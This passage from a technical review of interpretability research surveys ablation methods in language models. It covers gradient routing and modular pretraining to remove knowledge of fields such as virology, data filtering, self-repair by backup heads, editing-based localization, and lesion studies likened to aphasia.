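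Cloud and colleagues call the effect behind this advantage absorption. Neurons that have learned about forests from labelled stories also respond to unlabelled ones, so they already reduce the error on those stories and leave the other weights less to learn. The invented word "wint" had no effect on Bullinaria's reading network for the same reason.

A test on a model with 700 million parameters gave a less clear result. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. The loss increase was larger on biology only after the model was trained for 32 steps on web text and briefly retrained on two biology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level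 on biology and 0.03 above on web text.

### Memorization sinks

Deleting the chosen neurons can harm the network's other abilities because the rest of the network has learned to work with those neurons. *Memorization Sinks* demonstrates this with repeated stories rather than abilities. In one experiment, repeated stories updated only one group of MLP neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other stories updated only another group, the general neurons. The network learned more slowly than an ordinary one because the repeated stories did not update its general neurons. Deleting the memorization neurons also made it worse at predicting new stories, and this damage grew during training. Both groups were active whenever the network made a prediction, so the general neurons had adapted to the memorization neurons' output even though the two groups were updated separately.

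The paper's remedy is to share most neurons and switch the rest on selectively. In the small-scale tests, 70% of the MLP neurons were active for all text, and the other 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each passage had an identity number that switched on the same sinks every time the passage appeared, and every active neuron received updates. Patterns common to many passages build up in the shared neurons. Details of one passage tend to fade there because other passages overwrite them, but they last longer in the sinks, which are usually off. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool. This does little harm because no particular sink was on consistently enough during training for the shared neurons to depend on it. Maini and colleagues' example-tied dropout used the same idea in image networks.

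Without its sinks, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two-thirds the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so some memorization remained in the shared neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The method depends on recognizing repeats. It worked nearly as well when 10% of them had the wrong identity number, but much less well when 50% did.

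### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, returned to whole fields of knowledge. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target field and apply these rules:

| Training text | Weights in use | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target field | All | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
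| Labelled as text to keep | All but the reserved weights | All but the reserved weights |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The last rule trains the network to work without them, which should limit the kind of dependence that *Memorization Sinks* describes.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for that knowledge. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. They report results as a compute penalty, where 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less computation.

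| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out all four fields | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the freed computation to train on other topics. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it weakened the model far more in neighbouring fields than filtering out biology alone did. Whether removing the last few points of biology justifies that loss depends on how dangerous the remaining knowledge is. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models could learn a lot from the few articles that a filter misses.

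The 99% figure also overstates the deletion's effect. The model had never become good at biology because so few of its weights could learn from biology articles, so its penalty on the subject was already 85% before the deletion. A looser version reserved more neurons and also let biology text update the embeddings and the MLP blocks' output weights. Its biology penalty rose from 30% before the deletion to 88% after it, and before the deletion it had lost little performance on other topics. This version is the better example of ablation removing something a model had learned.

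### Separate modules for several fields

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They gave each of these four fields its own small module beside every MLP block. Text from a field always updated that field's module, and updated the shared weights half the time. General text always updated the shared weights, and a random module was switched on in a fifth of the general batches to accustom the network to running with and without a module.

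A developer can then turn off any module. Gradually turning one up from zero to full strength, which is progressive ablation in reverse, restored the model's performance in that module's field to the normal level. It left general performance unchanged and had almost no effect on other abilities.

Later work applies routing to larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes updates into small sets of weights added to a frozen model of up to 32 billion parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge within an already trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Hazardous text updates only a set of target experts, general text updates only the original experts, and both update the router. The attention weights and other shared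 parts stay frozen, so deleting the target experts can't remove any hazardous knowledge already stored in those parts.

### Leaving the text out

The simplest alternative is to filter the target field out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text on dual-use biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less harm to other abilities for the same loss of medical ability. In their largest models, token filtering slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computation.

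With perfect labels, filtering is the standard that other methods try to match. Roland and colleagues' method came close in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it did better than filtering when half the labels were missing. With its module off, their model was as good at a removed field as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model was as good as one 85% of the way through. Even the 60% level represents substantial ability in the field, partly because general text teaches some of what any field requires.

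Good labels are hard to get. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Filtering also produces only one version of a model per training run, whereas Roland and colleagues got five versions from a single run.

When harmful and harmless work require the same knowledge, neither approach can block the harmful use and keep the harmless one. Both also leave in-context learning in place, so a user may be able to supply the missing facts in the prompt.

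### Why built-in separation is weak evidence about ordinary training

Routing shows that a transformer can keep much of an ability in weights that a developer can delete. But the labels determined which weights learned what, so the result does not show that ordinary training separates abilities this way. Some evidence suggests that it often doesn't. *Memorization Sinks* found that pruning an ordinary network to remove random strings of tokens did less damage than pruning it to remove natural stories. The paper also proves, for a simplified linear network, that ordinary training memorizes a natural passage by reusing features that serve general prediction, even when separate features are available.

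These experiments add little support to the capacity argument. Shilov and colleagues set the size of the small part of each layer that held biology, so that size does not indicate how much of an ordinary network biology would occupy.

The connectionist view explains more, because absorption follows from error-driven learning, and an ability that depends on a small part of the network should be easy to delete whatever its content. Roland and colleagues' modules held a programming language as well as fact-heavy fields, and the same operation disabled both. How easily an ability could be removed depended on where training had put it, not on whether it was memorized or general.

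The designers of a routed network know that it has a removable part because they built one, so ablation only shows how well the training worked. In an ordinary network, the same pattern of loss would still need the controls that Bullinaria, Juola and Plunkett ask for before it could be taken as evidence of separate mechanisms. Proud and Fram's failure to remove Perl cleanly is likewise only weak evidence that Qwen3-8B has no weights specific to Perl.

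## What an ablation result shows about a mechanism

Interpretability researchers use ablation to work out which parts of an ordinary network produce an ability, since such a network lacks the labels and planned modules of a routed one. A drop in the score after an ablation can support four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about a part | What an experimenter has to observe |
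|---|---|
| It matters under this intervention | Replacing its output in one particular way lowers the score |
| It is necessary | The network can't do the task without it, whatever value replaces its output |
| It is sufficient | The score holds up when the rest of the network is ablated |
| It is specific to one ability | Removing it leaves other abilities intact |

Feucht and colleagues' work on addition in Llama-3.1-8B covers more of this table than most studies do. Zeroing 28 neurons in one layer ruined most of the model's addition, so those neurons matter under that intervention. Zeroing the layer's other MLP neurons did little harm, so the 28 are nearly sufficient for addition within that MLP block. The model also uses them for calendar questions, so they are not specific to plain sums. Zeroing alone can't show that they are necessary, because replacing their activations with another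 value might do less harm.

### Replacement values that later layers never meet

During training, each layer learns to handle the outputs that earlier layers normally produce. Ablating a part replaces its normal output with something else, which can do harm in two ways. The network can lose information about the input, which Li and Janson call "deletion". The replacement value can also do harm itself, by making the network treat the input as a different one or by pushing later activations outside their usual range. Li and Janson call this "spoofing", and unlike deletion, it does not reflect what the part contributed.

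"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" separates two sources of harm from ablation: losing a component's information, and spoofing, which is inserting a value that misleads the rest of the network. It compares them in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so any extra harm from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much harm as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. Almost nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing therefore came from the value zero rather than from the missing information.

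Optimal ablation is therefore a better test of necessity than the other methods, but it can miss some necessary parts. The constant is tuned on the task's own prompts, so it can supply whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name. A part whose only function was to signal this would look unnecessary.

The replacement value also affects tests of sufficiency, in which researchers keep a small set of parts and connections, called a circuit, and ablate the rest. With 1,000 connections kept, the loss of Li and Janson's best circuit for the name task was 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found that a circuit needs more parts to perform well when zeros replace everything outside it.

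### Parts that compensate at once

A part of a network can contribute heavily to an ability without being necessary for it, because other parts may compensate when it is removed. In a language model, this compensation can happen immediately, without retraining.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the model's chosen token, with the total effect of ablating it, which includes the resulting changes in all later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since losing a layer ought to disrupt the later layers that use its output. In the cases they traced, a later attention layer contributed more after the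 ablation, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary training text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

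If a head normally adds 0.5 to the right token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, a fixed step that divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size makes the remaining contributions larger. Zeroing a helpful head can therefore raise the right token's score even when no later head or MLP block changes its output.

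Ablating parts one at a time can miss the parts that compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that mainly supply the right name in the name task. The model's margin in favor of that name fell by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. They prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in any measurement of single parts in the intact network. They therefore ranked heads by how much each head's effect grew after the three main heads were removed. This ranking placed a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model.

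"Dormant" may be the wrong description of such parts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how models judge statements true or false. They paired each statement with a counterpart that had the opposite answer, and placed every ablation of a neuron on one scale:

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

Here a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the counterpart, m is the midpoint of the two, and v is the value the experimenter sets. The intact neuron is at λ = 1. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the counterpart's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Zeroing the neuron gives λ = −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's own value, so it reverses and exaggerates the signal instead of removing it.

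In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal from these core neurons in steps and measured the contribution E of later parts, which roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is a part's contribution at λ = 0, and the slope γ measures how that contribution changes with the core signal. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 parts counteract the core neurons in proportion to the signal, so weakening the signal reduces their opposition without any part having to switch on. A backup can also look dormant because its two terms cancel. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the part contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 once the signal is gone.

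Ahmad and colleagues tested the four models on only one kind of judgment, which they read from a single token. They chose parts whose output favored or suppressed words about truth. Seven attention heads in the name task also showed the linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

If performance stays flat early in a progressive ablation, that is weak evidence that the removed parts did nothing, because other parts may have compensated for them. An ability with backups may withstand light damage and then collapse once the damage reaches the backups too. If two abilities are equally concentrated in the intact network, one could still fail before the other just because it has fewer backups.

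### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often check a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing that part of the model and seeing whether its answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing. They added noise to the words naming the subject, which usually ruins the answer, then restored the normal MLP outputs in a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They changed facts with ROME, which edits one MLP matrix.

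Tracing results barely predicted edit success. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation should have been positive if facts were easiest to overwrite where tracing located them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

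One reason is that nearly every edit worked. Average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within a layer. The high success rate also shows why a successful edit is poor evidence of location. They point out that such an edit doesn't establish that the site is necessary for the change or the best place to make it.

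Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that an earlier comparison with random attention heads failed as a control because the edits were too weak to show what those heads could do. The earlier method had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 heads as the place where the model represents truthfulness. That method's edits made answers more truthful when applied to the chosen heads, but mostly not when applied to random heads. When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as the chosen one, and about as well as adjusting heads throughout the model. Of 24 single heads they tried at random, five were enough on their own.

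### Measuring the importance of small parts

An ablation effect also has to be large enough to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) examines this in four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. One model of each size had been trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Mishra defines a part's importance as the rise in loss on chosen tokens when its average output replaces its actual output.

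The choice of tokens to score mattered a great deal. The final answer has usually already appeared in the model's reasoning, so the model only has to copy it. The loss on the final-answer tokens was below 0.004 in every model, which leaves almost no signal. In the two imitators, one attention head received about 97% or more of all the importance.

Mishra then pruned the heads with the lowest scores. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, removing 40 or 44 of the 336 heads by the answer-based ranking left accuracy on school mathematics problems 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than removing the same number by a ranking based on the reasoning text. The results for the larger models were too variable to show which ranking was better. Mishra had predicted a larger drop in accuracy where importance was more concentrated, but the results did not support this. Loss on the reasoning text did not reliably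 indicate how much accuracy fell. In one larger model, the answer-based ranking gave a lower loss but also lower average accuracy.

Single-neuron measurements in the smaller imitator were mostly noise. The median effect of ablating one of its 250,880 MLP neurons was 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest change that Mishra could distinguish from rounding error. When Mishra ranked neurons separately on two halves of the data, the correlation between the rankings was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30, 0.78 for groups of 100 and above 0.8 for larger groups.

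The effects of ablating single neurons also did not sum to the effect of ablating them together. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects summed to an apparent benefit, but ablating the whole group harmed the model in 45 of them. Mishra attributes this to cancellation among the neurons, though measurement error could also contribute. Every single-neuron effect is measured against the same intact model's loss, so a tiny error in that baseline would shift all of them in the same direction, and adding 100 of them would multiply that error by 100.

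Mishra's threshold of about 100 neurons is not a general limit. Ahmad and colleagues traced 53% of the effect on a true-or-false verdict in Llama-3-8B to a single neuron. In Feucht and colleagues' addition experiment, 28 neurons account for most of the effect. Both studies chose neurons for a narrow task with a short answer, whereas Mishra averaged over long stretches of reasoning, in which any one neuron may matter for only a few tokens.

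Mishra also tried to isolate "reasoning-specific" importance by subtracting a part's importance for comparable text without reasoning. For attention heads, the resulting ranking differed from the ordinary one by about as much as it differed from itself between halves of the data. For neurons, Mishra ablated the top-ranked group of each kind and recorded the rise in loss on reasoning text:

| Neurons ablated | "Reasoning-specific" group | Generally important group |
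|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Removing random groups of neurons raised the loss by no more than 0.085. Both selected groups therefore matter for reasoning, but the group selected as specific to reasoning matters less. Keeping the generally important neurons would therefore protect reasoning better during pruning. The comparison doesn't rule out reasoning-specific neurons, because it covers only harm to reasoning, and removing a specific group would also have to do unusually little harm to other abilities. Mishra tested only one family of models, and only on mathematics.

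### Lesions modelled on aphasia

Two studies from 2026 compare damaged language models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. In January, Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, lesioned OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. They trained copies of each on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and identified the experts or neuron groups that contributed most to that training. They then damaged up to 2% of these units in the original models, by silencing them or giving them new random weights, and scored the models on the text-based parts of a clinical test.

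The targeted lesions lowered scores more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMo, the two kinds of targeted lesion ended at similarly low scores. In OLMoE, the scores differed more, and the Wernicke lesions lowered them faster. Sample answers also differed. OLMo with a Wernicke lesion answered "You are not an AI model" when asked how it was.

The lower scores are weak evidence that the chosen units are specific to a type of aphasia. Units that matter for all language would also contribute strongly to training on patients' speech, and damaging them would do more harm than damaging random units. The clinical score is a total across speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so a faster fall in it doesn't show a different kind of deficit.

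In May, Roll and colleagues recorded separate symptoms instead. They lesioned one weight matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters and had another AI model check 112,426 answers for symptoms of aphasia. Attention and MLP lesions did almost equal damage, producing at least one symptom in 56.8% and 59.4% of answers respectively, but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP lesions caused relatively more unclear meaning, stock phrases and drift from the topic, while attention lesions caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. The difference was small, but it remained when they compared lesions with similar symptom totals and when they replaced weights with averages instead of zeros.

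The symptoms combined differently in the models than in patients. In a subset that experts had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three did in the models' texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 from models. Lesioned models got stuck repeating themselves far more often than people did, partly because the researchers always took the most probable next word. Like the January study, Roll and colleagues found some lesions whose effects resembled one type of aphasia more than others. But a few shared symptoms are poor evidence of a shared mechanism when the rest of the pattern differs.

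### Controls for a claim about mechanism

Random ablations of equal size show how much damage to expect from any ablation of that size, but a few of them are not enough. When Mishra ablated one random early head at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model, two of the three ablations changed accuracy by less than two points and the other lowered it by 45. Testing only one random head could have suggested that such ablations do little damage or a lot. Matching size alone may also not be enough, because a chosen ablation usually does more damage than a random one. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the damage and depth of the chosen set. Ablating these sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were removed rather than on the amount of damage.

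Repeating an ablation with a different method helps show whether the effect comes from the missing component or from the way it was removed. An easy check is to replace activations with their averages instead of zeros, and optimal ablation is a stricter one. Claims about the order in which abilities fail should also be tested by removing different kinds of components, because removing whole layers and removing scattered weights can give conflicting orders.

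The tasks also need to be similarly difficult, meaning that the intact model scores above chance and about equally well on each, and that they share an answer format. Merullo and colleagues came close to this by comparing trivia questions with and without a passage. The amount of ablation matters too. Mishra found that accuracy stays near normal as heads are removed and then drops steeply, and that every method looks equally bad after the drop. The study therefore compares rankings at the point where each model has lost half its accuracy.

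Finally, the experimenter should restore the part and see whether the ability returns. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this after damaging each expert in OLMoE, before testing the next. Putting the original weights back always restores the original network, so this check mainly confirms that nothing else has changed. Causal tracing reveals more because it restores one part's normal output while the rest stays disturbed, which tests whether that part is sufficient to bring the ability back.

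Holding suspected backups at their normal output tests compensation in a similar way. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and held the backups' outputs at their intact-model values, the margin for the right name fell sharply, which confirms that the backups' reaction had preserved it. Wang, Sun and colleagues also froze the damaged experts and retrained the healthy ones, which recovered some of the lost language ability. Retraining can't substitute for restoration, though, because it shows that the remaining experts could learn the task but doesn't show what the damaged ones had contributed.
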